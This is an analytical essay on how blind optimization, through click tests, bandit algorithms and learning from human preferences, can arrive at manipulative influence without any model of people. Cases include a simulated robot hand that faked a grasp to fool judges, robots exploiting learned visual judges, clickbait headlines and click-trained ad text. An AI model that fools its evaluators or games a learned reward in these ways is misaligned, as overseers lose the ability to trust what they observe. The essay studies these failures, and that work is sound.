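# How optimization finds ways to manipulate people without a model of their minds

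## What it means to manipulate people without modelling them

Manipulation is influence that gets people to act by misleading them, wearing them down or getting round their judgement, rather than by giving them good reasons. Most people think it depends on insight into the victim, as when a con artist reads his mark or an advertiser studies what the public fears. Definitions of online manipulation often assume this too. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), define it as the use of information technology to influence decisions covertly "by targeting and exploiting" people's vulnerabilities, which seems to require a system that knows what those vulnerabilities are. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025), a paper on misleading interface designs, explicitly assumes that a manipulating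 system has some knowledge of a person and uses it to predict what that person intends.

Many computer systems influence people without representing their beliefs, desires or weaknesses. They use black-box optimization, which means they try inputs, measure the results and keep whatever scores best, with no description of what produces those results. Such a system can still settle on what a manipulator would have chosen.

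This possibility bears on a proposal in AI safety. In the 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant urged researchers to put more work into advanced AI that does without models of people (human-model-free AI), partly because manipulating people is "much easier with access to a good psychological model of humans". That leaves open how hard manipulation is without such a model. If trial and error finds ways to manipulate people anyway, then withholding the model prevents only some manipulation. The best available evidence on how easily trial and error finds these ways comes from real cases of blind search.

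### The optimization loop

In the basic procedure, an optimizer produces some variants, shows them to people, measures the response, keeps or adjusts the variants that did best, and starts again.

Suppose an online shop offers a paid membership on the last page of its checkout. The owner writes three texts for the button: "Join for £6 a month", "Try membership" and "Continue". Clicking any of them buys the membership. A program shows each visitor one of the three at random and counts how often each is shown and clicked. After 3,000 visitors, a thousand for each text, the first text has 30 clicks, the second 45 and the third 110. The program drops the first two. The owner, or a text generator, then supplies new variants of the third ("Next", "Continue to delivery") for a second round.

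Anyone who looks at the page can guess that "Continue" won because visitors mistake it for the next step of the purchase they are already making. The program cannot represent that explanation, because it stores only three pairs of numbers. It would run unchanged if those numbers described valves and litres of water instead of buttons and clicks.

Each button text is a variant, one of the versions that the search compares. The click is the response signal, the measured human reaction that the search is meant to raise; in other systems it is a purchase, time spent or an approval. One round of the procedure is an A/B test, in which an operator randomly assigns users to two or more variants and compares the response signal across the groups. Because the assignment is random, each group has a similar mix of hurried and careful visitors, so the operator can attribute the difference to the button.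 In the simplest A/B tests a person still decides what to do with the result, but the philosopher Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points to automated tools that run the test and then install the winning design without waiting for a person to decide.

A shop with ten thousand candidate texts cannot show each of them to a thousand people. It might instead fit a response predictor, a learned function f(x, h) that maps a variant x, and perhaps a user's history h, to the expected response. A predictor fitted to this shop's records would probably assign high values to short, vague texts without containing any explicit psychology. Or the shop might search against a surrogate, a system that takes the place of people during the search, in the hope that what works on it also works on them. An explicit human model is a component that someone built to represent how people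 think, feel or decide. In the shop, it might include a variable for whether the visitor believes that the button leads to the delivery page. The line between a response predictor and a human model is debatable. Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* counts even a learned predictor of people's yes-or-no approval as a human model.

They also distinguish two places where human judgement can enter. In-loop optimization uses people's responses to steer every step of the search, as in the button example. In outer-loop optimization, people only accept or reject finished results, and engineers revise the system and run it again after a rejection. This also favours whatever gets past the people who do the checking, even though it looks safer.

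### Four dimensions of manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) wanted a notion that would cover systems whose designers never set out to manipulate anyone. They describe possible definitions along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A blind search can easily meet the criteria for incentives, covertness and harm, but intent is more difficult.

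A system has an incentive for a behaviour, roughly, when that behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues make this more exact with causal influence diagrams, graphs that trace how a system's decisions affect its score. If a path from decision to score runs through some feature of a person, the system has an incentive to control that feature. For the shop, the path runs from the button text to what the visitor believes the button does, then to the click and the score. The program therefore has an incentive to produce a false belief, even though beliefs appear only in the analyst's diagram and not in the program. A system may still fail to act on an incentive because it has too little data or too weak a search.

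Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Blind search is covert almost by default, since a visitor sees one button and no sign of the other two, and even the owner may not understand why the winner won. It is less clear whether manipulation has to be covert. Carroll and colleagues lean towards yes, on the grounds that influence people know about is persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they don't. Klenk disagrees, and gives the counterexample of a "roach motel", a subscription that is simple to start and exhausting to cancel, which A/B tests could plausibly produce. It works even though its victims often know what the company is doing to them. Nagging and guilt trips, both standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), are hardly secret either.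 It seems better to treat covertness as a common feature of manipulation than as a requirement.

Carroll and colleagues cite a counterfactual definition of harm, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. A visitor who pays £6 a month for a membership she never meant to buy clearly fits this definition. In other cases it is harder to say what would have happened without the action, since people change whether or not a system influences them, and often for the better. Manipulation also does not require harm. A hospital might trick patients into choosing the treatment that is best for them, and many people would still call that manipulative.

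That leaves intent. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The program keeps three running totals and doesn't plan anything, so it lacks intent in this sense. The paper also reports a more detailed definition by Hal Ashton, a co-author. By his definition, a system intends a result if alternatives exist, the system can observe when the result occurs, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits it. A click meets these conditions, because the program has alternatives, records clicks, keeps a tally that amounts to a forecast of about 11 clicks per hundred showings, and is scored on clicks. The program can neither observe nor foresee the visitor's misunderstanding, so in this thin sense it intends the click but not the deception.

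Definitions of manipulation include intent to exclude accidents. A system that is still exploring may do something covert and harmful once, by chance, and it would be odd to call that manipulation. The first time the program showed "Continue" was such an accident. By the ten-thousandth time it was no longer an accident, because the program was showing the text as a result of its effect on earlier visitors. Selection produces the regularity that intent was supposed to guarantee, without any planning.

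### Whether manipulation needs a manipulator

Many philosophers would say that manipulation requires intent. On Robert Noggle's account, a manipulative act is one by which an agent *intentionally* influences another person's attitudes so that they fall short of the standards for such attitudes. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls this account the most significant of the recent attempts to clarify the concept. On this account, a button that misleads visitors isn't manipulative unless an agent means to mislead them, much as a badly placed road sign misleads drivers without manipulating them.

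*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a short essay for general readers, gives a good argument for keeping intent in the definition of manipulation. Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger at dinner who looks like his former drinking partner, and is overwhelmed by a desire to get drunk. The stranger's face has changed what Daniel wants and bypassed his reasoning, but nobody has manipulated him. A definition that mentions only the effect on the victim would wrongly include this case.

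The essay proposes a condition about explanation instead of one about intention. On this account, a feature is manipulative if it tends to bypass people's rational decision-making *and* is there partly because it has that tendency. The stranger's face doesn't meet the second condition. The "Continue" button meets both, since the loop kept it for the clicks it drew, and most of those clicks came from a misunderstanding. Klenk reaches a similar view by a different argument. He defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective, where the aim of revealing reasons to the other person doesn't explain the choice of means, and "aim" can be read as function. His blog post *Rethinking Manipulation* describes many online influences as non-accidental even though they are non-intentional.

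Another response keeps the requirement of intent but looks for that intent in the designer. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) applies this to companion chatbots, where it works because the maker openly set out to create an emotional connection with users. It works less well for a shop owner who switches on an automated test and wants only more sales. To count him as a manipulator, we need a looser requirement, such as the philosopher Marcia Baron's combination of an aim with recklessness about how one reaches it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry revised in 2026, describes a nearly identical case, in which an algorithm tries out interface variations and keeps those that increase a target behaviour. The entry presents these answers and others without choosing among them.

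The disagreement matters a good deal for blame and law, but less for whether a search with no model of people can find the methods a manipulator would use. Both sides can accept a description like the encyclopedia's: influences that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them deliberately. Of the intent-free accounts, the one built on explanation fits blind search best. Klenk worries that his criterion might make generative AI systems manipulative by necessity. The same worry applies to A/B tests, because a program that maximizes clicks takes no account of reasons, even when the clearest and most honest button wins.

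### Exploits and preferences

An exploit is a variant that raises the response signal by misleading people or bypassing their judgement, not by serving them better. Plenty of winning variants aren't exploits, and an honest button may win just because people like it more. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, draws the contrast according to whether the influence serves the designer's objectives or the user's "reflective interests".

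The response signal cannot separate the two. Let s be the number of clicks from visitors who understand the offer and want it, and m the number from visitors who don't understand it. The program sees only s + m. Suppose the true figures in the shop were these:

| Button text | s (understood and wanted) | m (misunderstood) | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join for £6 a month | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Try membership | 42 | 3 | 45 |
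| Continue | 25 | 85 | 110 |

"Try membership" beats the plain text mainly because more people like the sound of it. "Continue" attracts fewer willing members than either, yet it wins by a wide margin. This is because a search that maximizes s + m favors whichever term offers larger gains, which in this shop is m.

Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the loop. If most of the 110 cancel when the first charge appears on their bank statement, they never wanted the membership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Alan Strudler's description of manipulation as a chain of events that has its effect "only because the person is unaware of that chain", which suggests a second check: rerunning the test with the price printed beside the button. If clicks on "Continue" fall from 110 to about 25, the text was an exploit. This second check can't detect a roach motel, because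 its victims already know what is happening to them.

Researchers can also ask people directly. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users in advance what they would want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Both kinds of answer can be unreliable, because people tend to agree with whatever a question implies and can be wrong about what a system did to them. Their approval may also be a result of the influence. Klenk imagines a system that shifts its users' views of what counts as manipulation, so that they come to find its methods legitimate. He proposes instead comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons to that user. This comparison is simple for the shop, because a button meant to inform would mention the price.

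Choosing a comparison is much harder for a news feed, which has no obviously neutral version. The feed could be compared with random posts, posts in chronological order, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and Carroll and colleagues point out that choosing among these involves a judgement about which changes in people are acceptable. Without any of this evidence, a rise in the response signal shows that the search found something that works on people, but not whether it was an exploit.

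### Five questions for every case

Real systems differ from the shop in ways that change what they are evidence for. Five questions bring the differences out.

1. What did the search vary? A program that can change only one word on a button has few exploits within reach. One that can change a whole conversation has many more.
2. Who or what produced the variants? If the shop owner wrote "Continue" because he suspected that it would confuse people, the psychological insight was his and the search merely confirmed it. Variants from a random generator make far stronger evidence that blind search can find exploits unaided.
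3. What did it measure? Clicks, purchases, minutes and approval reward different tricks. A signal that arrives a month later, such as members who have stayed, would have counted against "Continue".
4. What did the system hold about people? The answer may be bare totals, a response predictor, a surrogate or an explicit human model, and some systems combine them.
5. What did it find, and how good is the evidence that it was an exploit and not something people preferred?

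## A simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short videos and asking which came closer to the goal. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it seemed to the judges to be holding the object. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the OpenAI blog post that announced the method, describes the failure and shows it in an animation.

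The variants here were the robot's movements, which were random at first, so this case is better evidence than the shop's buttons that blind search can find an exploit without help.

### Learning from pairwise comparisons

Reinforcement learning improves a policy, the part of a system that chooses its actions, by making actions that lead to more reward more likely. Somebody has to specify the reward, and it is hard to write a formula for a good grasp. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the technical paper behind the blog post, fitted the reward to people's choices instead. Three processes run side by side:

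1. The policy acts in a simulator, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to raise the predicted reward.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person marks one clip as better, calls them equal or answers "can't tell".
3. A neural network, the reward predictor, adjusts its estimates to fit the choices collected so far.

The predictor scored the policy's practice because people were too slow to do it themselves. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison, and such policies can need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, so people judged less than 1% of the behaviour.

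The predictor gives a reward to every time step. Let R_A be the sum of these rewards over clip A, and R_B the sum over clip B. The method assumes that a person prefers A with probability

P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

If R_A is 2 and R_B is 1, this comes to 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the difference between the two sums matters, as with the Elo ratings of two chess players. Fitting the predictor means changing its rewards so that the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made. If the judge picks B in this example, fitting raises R_B and lowers R_A.

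People sometimes choose the wrong clip even when the other is obviously better, so Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. This changes the 73% to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 71%, and caps the prediction at 95%, however large the difference in reward. It accounts for errors unrelated to what the clips show. *B-Pref* (2021), a later benchmark for such methods, simulates judges with more flaws, including a tendency to give more weight to the end of a clip. But neither random errors nor this tendency resembles the error of a judge who sees the same illusion every time.

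The method worked well on many tasks. Its best-known success is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons. People made these in less than an hour, while the policy practiced for about 70 hours in simulation. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but OpenAI describes the backflip it produced as much less elegant.

### How a policy could drift into faking a grasp

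OpenAI published no record of how the hand's training went, so the following is a reconstruction from the way the method works.

At first the hand moves at random. It will almost never grasp the object, because the fingers have to close around it at the right place and time. It is much more likely to pass between the camera and the object, since it only has to be somewhere along the line between them. On a flat screen the hand then overlaps the object. The judge only has to say which of two clips is closer to a grasp, so a hand that seems to touch the object beats one that waves about in empty space, even if she isn't convinced that she is seeing a grasp.

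Suppose that judges prefer the overlapping hand in 80% of such comparisons. With the allowance for slips, the best fit has 0.9p + 0.05 = 0.8, where p is the probability from the formula. This gives p = 0.83 and a reward difference of about 1.6 in favour of the overlapping hand. Without the allowance, the difference would be about 1.4. The allowance therefore makes the error in the reward slightly worse, because it treats some of the judges who weren't fooled as having pressed the wrong key.

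The predictor then generalizes. In the paper's robotics tasks it was a small network with two layers of 64 units that took the robot's observations and actions as input. If the grasping task used the same design, hand positions close to the approved ones would also have received higher predicted rewards. A policy can then improve gradually, since each small move towards the line between camera and object slightly raises the predicted reward. As the policy makes these moves, more clips show the hand overlapping the object, and judges start to compare fake grasps with one another. They will presumably favour the more convincing ones, so later rounds of feedback improve the illusion.

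The policy might eventually produce a real grasp, but from that camera it could look the same as a fake. If judges split evenly between the two, the fitted difference in reward is zero and the policy gains nothing by switching. The fake is also easier to repeat. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 cases of surprising AI behaviour, that the hand did not need the fine motor skills required to handle objects.

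None of this requires the system to represent a camera or an onlooker. As Dharna and colleagues stress, the judges saw the scene from a single viewpoint. The approved hand positions would all lie between the object and the camera, and the predictor only has to give those positions high values. An analyst could work out where the camera stood by drawing lines from the object through those positions, but the system doesn't need that information. If someone moved the camera to the side, the policy would keep putting the hand in the old place, now in plain view, until new judgements lowered the reward for it.

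### What the white lines repaired

OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the judges to estimate depth. The post mentions no change to the learning algorithm, which suggests that the algorithm had been working and the flaw lay in what the judges could see. Like printing the price beside the shop's button, the repair gave people information they had been missing. Once the judges had it, the fake grasp stopped winning their approval, so they must have approved it earlier because they misperceived the scene, not because they liked hands in that position.

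The white lines were a narrow fix, though, because they wouldn't help judges who misjudged how firmly the fingers held the object. Someone also had to notice that the grasp was fake and realize that the judges needed a depth cue.

Collecting more judgements from the same camera would probably not have helped either. Christiano and colleagues report a different kind of failure in the video game Pong. When they collected judgements only at the start of training, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies. The predictor was wrong about what people wanted, and fresh judgements during training prevented this. In the grasping task, the predictor was apparently right about what the judges would approve, so fresh judgements would have confirmed its predictions. Careful instructions also fail to correct this kind of error. The paper's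 contractors, who judged other tasks, were told to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". But a judge who is fooled believes she has witnessed a grasp, so she has no reason to answer "can't tell".

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this point. It distinguishes a behaviour's true value, G, from G_obs, the value a judge expects after seeing only part of what happened. If training takes the judge's evaluations at face value, then even with unlimited data it favours the policy with the highest average G_obs. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else 0, and a judge who sees the fake is 80% sure it is real. The fake then has a G of 0 and a G_obs of 0.8. The paper uses the term "deceptive inflation" for policies that appear to achieve more than they do, regardless of intent. It also shows that the gap would disappear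 if the judge knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, which it calls unrealistic.

### Whether the reward predictor models the judge

In the terms of the shop example, the reward predictor is a response predictor, but there is also a good case for calling it a model of the judge. Christiano and colleagues describe the reward as a hidden factor that explains the human's judgements, and the 10% allowance is an assumption about people. The grasping task supports this reading, because the predictor was apparently a good guide to approval even though it was a poor guide to grasping. The predictor also counts as a model of the judge under Kumar and Garrabrant's broad definition.

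On the other hand, the assumptions about people are few, and the researchers fixed them in advance. The learned part is a predictor that maps the robot's behaviour to a number, with no variable for what the judge believes or can see. In many experiments, the researchers replaced the human judge with a program that compared the true scores, and fitted the same kind of predictor to its answers. The white lines changed the human judges' choices without changing what the hand could do. A predictor that takes only positions and movements as input cannot predict such a change and has to learn it from new choices. A model that represented the judge's eyesight might have predicted it.

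In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose adding a model of the judge's beliefs, which the predictor lacks. Standard training attributes her approval to what the hand did. If the system also modelled her belief that the hand had closed around the object, it could attribute the approval to grasping, which is what she meant to reward. Their work is theoretical, and they do not test the idea on a robot. Their proposal complicates the case for withholding human models, because it would use an explicit one to correct an exploit that arose without it.

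### The limits of the evidence and later cases

The robot hand case shows that such an exploit can happen, but there is too little evidence to tell how often to expect it. OpenAI does not report how often the fake grasp appeared, how many training runs produced it, who the judges were or how many comparisons they made. The technical paper doesn't include the grasping task. The 900 comparisons were for the backflip, which the researchers judged themselves, and should not be taken as the number needed to produce behavior that fools people. Dharna and colleagues checked some of their cases with the original researchers, but for this one they only quote the 2017 post and add no new data.

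No published study seems to have repeated the experiment with human judges, although the same training method later became standard for chatbots. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) applied the same formula to nine video games and also found policies that exploited the reward model, but a program replaced the human judge in most of its experiments. People still compare pairs of robot runs in *RoboArena* (2025), a project for evaluating robot policies. In 11% of comparisons, their preference did not match the scores they had given the two runs for partial success. When two runs both nearly completed the task, one evaluator preferred the run with more decisive movements. Training on such preferences could reward movements that look confident as well as success, but *RoboArena* collected them to evaluate policies, so they don't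 show what optimizing for them would produce.

Much of the recent evidence concerns neural networks that score a robot's performance from camera images, which also have trouble with hidden objects. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which introduces a reward model that can use several cameras, reports that two existing single-view models classified fewer than 40% of runs correctly, mainly because they lost track of an object when the hand covered it. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 automated judges on 1,117 videos of real robots. None could signal that the decisive view was missing. Extra cameras helped the models that took each view as a separate input.

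These tests involve no optimization against the judge. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) added this step by training a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using a learned visual judge's scores as the reward. Success rose by about 10 percentage points from 17.2%, but so did the rate of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, which started at 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of success, success rose by about 14 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed. On a physical robot, training against the visual judge raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%. A person would easily notice the wrong drawer, so we can't infer much from these figures about how often people would be fooled.

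The findings of Luo and colleagues support the reconstruction of how the hand went wrong. The researchers explain their result by the rule that training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Most failed attempts at the drawer made little progress and scored low, so opening the wrong drawer improved the score even when the judge scored real successes higher. Similarly, a fake grasp only had to look better than aimless waving. The researchers tested the rule on a second task, stacking cubes, by predicting which of three arrangements training would exploit. Stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two.

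## Headlines and messages selected by click tests

OpenAI published almost no data about the people its robot hand fooled, but there is far more evidence about headlines. Upworthy, a US website known for stories people shared on Facebook, tested headlines on its visitors for years, and researchers have released the results of 32,487 tests. In one respect these tests are weaker evidence about blind search than the robot hand is, because Upworthy's writers had readers in mind when they wrote the headlines, whereas the robot's first movements were random.

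### How newsrooms test headlines

Newsrooms run A/B tests on headlines, usually on the homepage. A writer or editor loads several headlines for the same story, often two to five, into a testing system. The response signal is normally the click-through rate (clicks divided by showings). Hagar and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing*, interviewed ten people who work with such systems, mostly in newsrooms. Political campaigns can test messages in much the same way. For example, a campaign can try several email subject lines on small random parts of its mailing list, then send the best one to everyone else.

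*A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes two drawbacks of testing headlines for the first hour after publication, as Yahoo's front page did. News goes stale quickly, so that hour accounted for about 24% of all showings, and an article with three headlines used two thirds of those on the losing headlines. The result could also go out of date, since a winner's click rate after the test differed by 12% on average from its rate during the test.

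### Multi-armed bandits and Thompson sampling

A multi-armed bandit algorithm reduces the number of visitors who see the worse headline by moving them towards the better one while the test is still running. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds. To learn more about a doubtful machine, he has to spend coins he could have put into the best machine so far. In a headline test, each headline is a machine and each click is a payout.

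Mao and colleagues used Thompson sampling, a popular bandit method. For each headline, the program stores a probability distribution over possible click rates. This is a beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), with a mean of α / (α + β). Every headline starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates between 0 and 100% as equally likely. A click adds 1 to α, and a showing without a click adds 1 to β. For each visitor, the program draws one random number from each distribution and shows the headline with the highest number. A headline with little data has a wide distribution, so its number is sometimes high enough for the program to show it again.

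Suppose an editor writes a plain headline, "School to close its pool in June", and a teaser, "You won't believe what this school is closing". The program updates its distributions after every 1,000 visitors. With invented click counts, three updates might go like this:

| Batch | Plain: clicks / showings | Teaser: clicks / showings | Plain after update | Teaser after update | Teaser's share of next batch |
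|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 / 500 | 5 / 500 | Beta(9, 493) | Beta(6, 496) | 21% |
| 2 | 7 / 790 | 6 / 210 | Beta(16, 1276) | Beta(12, 700) | 78% |
| 3 | 2 / 220 | 16 / 780 | Beta(18, 1494) | Beta(28, 1464) | 94% |

After the first batch, the plain headline has an estimated click rate of 9/502, or 1.8%, compared with 1.2% for the teaser. But the two distributions overlap so much that the teaser has a 21% chance of producing the higher draw. It therefore gets about 210 of the next 1,000 visitors, and six of them click. After that batch, the estimates are 1.2% for the plain headline and 1.7% for the teaser, so most of the third batch sees the teaser. An ordinary test that ended after the first batch would have chosen the plain headline.

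A bandit loses fewer clicks while searching for the best headline, but it still selects for clicks. Mao and colleagues used real traffic figures and simulated clicks to compare the one-hour test with their bandit, which updated every five minutes for 48 hours. The bandit collected 3.69% more clicks overall and 13.54% more in the first hour. Off-the-shelf newsroom software now offers this method. Parse.ly's *How Headline Testing works* describes Thompson sampling with up to ten headlines per article, and Arc XP's *Getting started with content testing and Bandito* describes another bandit for the same purpose.

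### The Upworthy archive

Upworthy ran ordinary A/B tests, with an editor in charge of each one. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains every test from 24 January 2013 to 30 April 2015. The tests compared 150,817 "packages", each consisting of a headline, an image and sometimes a short description. In total, the packages were shown about 538 million times and received 8.2 million clicks. The website assigned each browser session to a package at random and ran only one test at a time. Editors watched the counts on a dashboard and stopped the test when they were satisfied. They could revise the packages and test again, and they sometimes published a package other than the best performer.

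The randomization appears to have failed between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. Matias (2024) explains that another researcher had noticed that some tests did not show their versions equally often. The likely cause was a cache, a service that stores copies of web pages to cope with heavy traffic. It probably gave everyone the same version for a while, then the next one, so a difference in clicks could reflect the time of day or a change in the audience instead of the headline. The fault may have affected 22% of the tests, and Matias advises researchers to exclude these from any study of cause and effect. The teams that had already published such studies repeated their analyses without them, and none of the findings changed materially.

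In the best-known of these studies, *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) compared 53,699 headlines from 12,448 tests, using a dictionary to count positive and negative words. They fixed their hypotheses before they received most of the data. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% in relative terms, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word adds roughly three clicks per 10,000 showings.

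An editor could hardly have learned from a single test that negative words attract clicks. The average package received about 54 clicks, and an extra negative word would have added roughly one more. The pattern only becomes visible across thousands of tests, although an operator who keeps choosing the winning headlines would benefit from it without noticing it. Upworthy's headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones, in keeping with its reputation for uplifting stories. The study therefore shows that click tests favor negative words, but not that they had already turned Upworthy's headlines negative.

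Alarming headlines also didn't consistently get more clicks. Words associated with sadness raised the click rate, but words associated with fear lowered it, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The result for anger was inconclusive. Word counts don't measure whether a headline is accurate. Robertson and colleagues also had no data on individual readers, and they caution that a preference for negative words doesn't mean readers felt worse.

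### Whether the winning headlines were exploits

Upworthy's habit of leaving out what the story was about is a better candidate for an exploit than negative wording, since sad news may call for sad words. *Te Ahorré Un Click* ("I saved you a click"), a 2025 paper on Spanish news, defines clickbait as text that deliberately omits information to make readers curious enough to click.

Robertson and colleagues print the results of a few tests. In one, for a story about a little girl and five cartoons, the winning headline was "I Knew Which One She's Pick, But It Still Crushed Me", with a click rate of 1.10%. It mentions neither the girl nor the cartoons, and a headline that mentioned both reached 0.83%. In another test, the most informative headline won. It explained that some pranksters had set up a fake agency to mock people's attitudes to immigrants. Its click rate was 0.65%, compared with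 0.41% for a headline that promised a laugh without giving the reason. The paper doesn't list the number of showings for these examples, so luck may account for part of the differences.

Leaving something out of a headline is less clearly deceptive than the shop's "Continue" button, because a curious reader knows that she is missing something and clicks to find out what it is. The headline misleads her if it suggests that the answer will be worth her time when it won't be. All the headlines in a test led to the same article, so the winner's extra clicks came from people whom the headline had convinced that the story was worth opening. Some of them were probably right, but the archive doesn't record what readers did after they clicked, so it can't be used to separate these people from the disappointed ones.

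According to *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* (2019), Facebook measured how long people spent reading a story and treated a quick return to Facebook as a sign of regret. In November 2013, it began to show stories that people left quickly less prominently. Upworthy's business then collapsed, and a year later the site was down to 20 million visitors a month. If this account is correct, many of Upworthy's clicks had come from people who did not like what they found.

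The reading times are not conclusive, since someone who leaves after ten seconds may have learned all she wanted to know. It is also uncertain whether Facebook caused the collapse. Robertson and colleagues found that later stories had much lower click rates even on Upworthy's own site. Readers may have learned to distrust the headlines, or they may have grown bored with a style that many other publishers had copied.

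Research on broader harm gives mixed results. Munger, Luca and colleagues (2020), in *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust, and Learning*, found that clickbait headlines had no effect on readers' trust in the media, political polarization or memory for information. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* cites earlier research suggesting that a headline can leave a false impression even when the article itself corrects it. PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* reports on five further experiments, in which sensational titles made readers more sceptical at first but more inclined to believe the claims later. These studies examine clickbait and sensational headlines in general, so they don't measure how many winners of click tests mislead people.

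Editors can reply that the tests show what readers want. People may say they want good news, but they click in private, and Robertson and colleagues argue that clicks are a more direct measure of what people want to read than shares, which depend partly on concern for reputation. An important story also helps nobody if its headline puts everyone off, and an interviewee of Hagar and Diakopoulos thought the older tradition of cautious headlines confused being ethical with being dull.

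This defence works well for topic and tone, which a reader can judge before clicking. It works badly for information that the headline leaves out, because a reader clicks on the basis of what she expects and can't tell whether the answer was worth having until she has read it. Mao and colleagues suggest giving less weight to clicks that lead to only a short visit, so that the response signal partly reflects readers' judgments after clicking. On the available evidence, some winning headlines were probably exploits and many were not, but nobody has measured the proportions.

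### What testing does to the people who write

Upworthy's staff wrote the headlines, and its program counted the clicks. Writers commonly had to propose 25 headlines for each story, and they and their editors chose the most promising ones to test. According to Matias and colleagues, staff described the process as imagining the most influential packages they could and comparing them. Much of the psychological insight therefore came from the staff before any visitor saw a headline, and the test selected among their guesses about what would work.

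Test results also influenced the headlines that writers tried later. In the newsrooms that Hagar and Diakopoulos studied, staff used tests to train junior writers and to set rules, such as including numbers and naming well-known people. Some ran fewer tests over time because the rules had stopped changing. Optimization continued partly through the writers, who had learned which wordings win and used them from the start.

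One interviewee said that reporters had admitted to writing "very clickbaity headlines" to win the test and get more prominence on the site. Yet eight of the ten interviewees said they disliked clickbait, and most treated it as a thing of the past. They relied on editors to keep headlines accurate, and editors could veto a version they considered false. Editors can use this veto more easily against factual errors than against headlines that are true but leave out the point. The veto was also weaker in two newsrooms where the system automatically installed the winning headline.

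Testing also shifted authority toward the staff who ran the tests, who could present reader data as neutral evidence in arguments with journalists. One gave the example that people click on puppies more than on babies. The study is small, though, and its participants were mainly people who ran or promoted testing, not the reporters and editors whose headlines they tested.

### Advertisements trained on clicks

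Language models can now supply the variants too. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023), a survey, traces the idea of training a text generator on predicted clicks to work from 2019, before current chatbots. The best evidence from real use comes from Meta, which offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their text. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues trained AdLlama, a model for this tool, on the clicks of Facebook users.

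They started from past advertisements that people had written in several versions, with the same image and the same target audience. Each pair of versions became one comparison, in which the text with the higher click rate counted as the preferred one. The researchers fitted a reward model to these pairs with the same kind of formula that turned the robot judges' choices into rewards. This gave them a response predictor r(x, y), where x is the advertiser's original text and y a rewritten version. They then used reinforcement learning to make the language model favour texts with a high value of

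r(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y).

KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting version, and the constants β and α set the strength of the two penalties. The researchers added the length penalty because the model otherwise tended to write text that was too long.

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model that only imitated good advertisements. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, about 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the improvement from just under 1% to about 13%, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, which suggests they liked its proposals better.

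Nobody has shown that the extra clicks came from exploits. The trial measured clicks, showings and the number of ads. The researchers chose clicks over purchases because purchases are rarer and noisier. A text would have scored well if it got more clicks, whether it described the product more clearly or exaggerated it. Advertisers had to approve each text, but they also gain from exaggeration, at least until customers complain.

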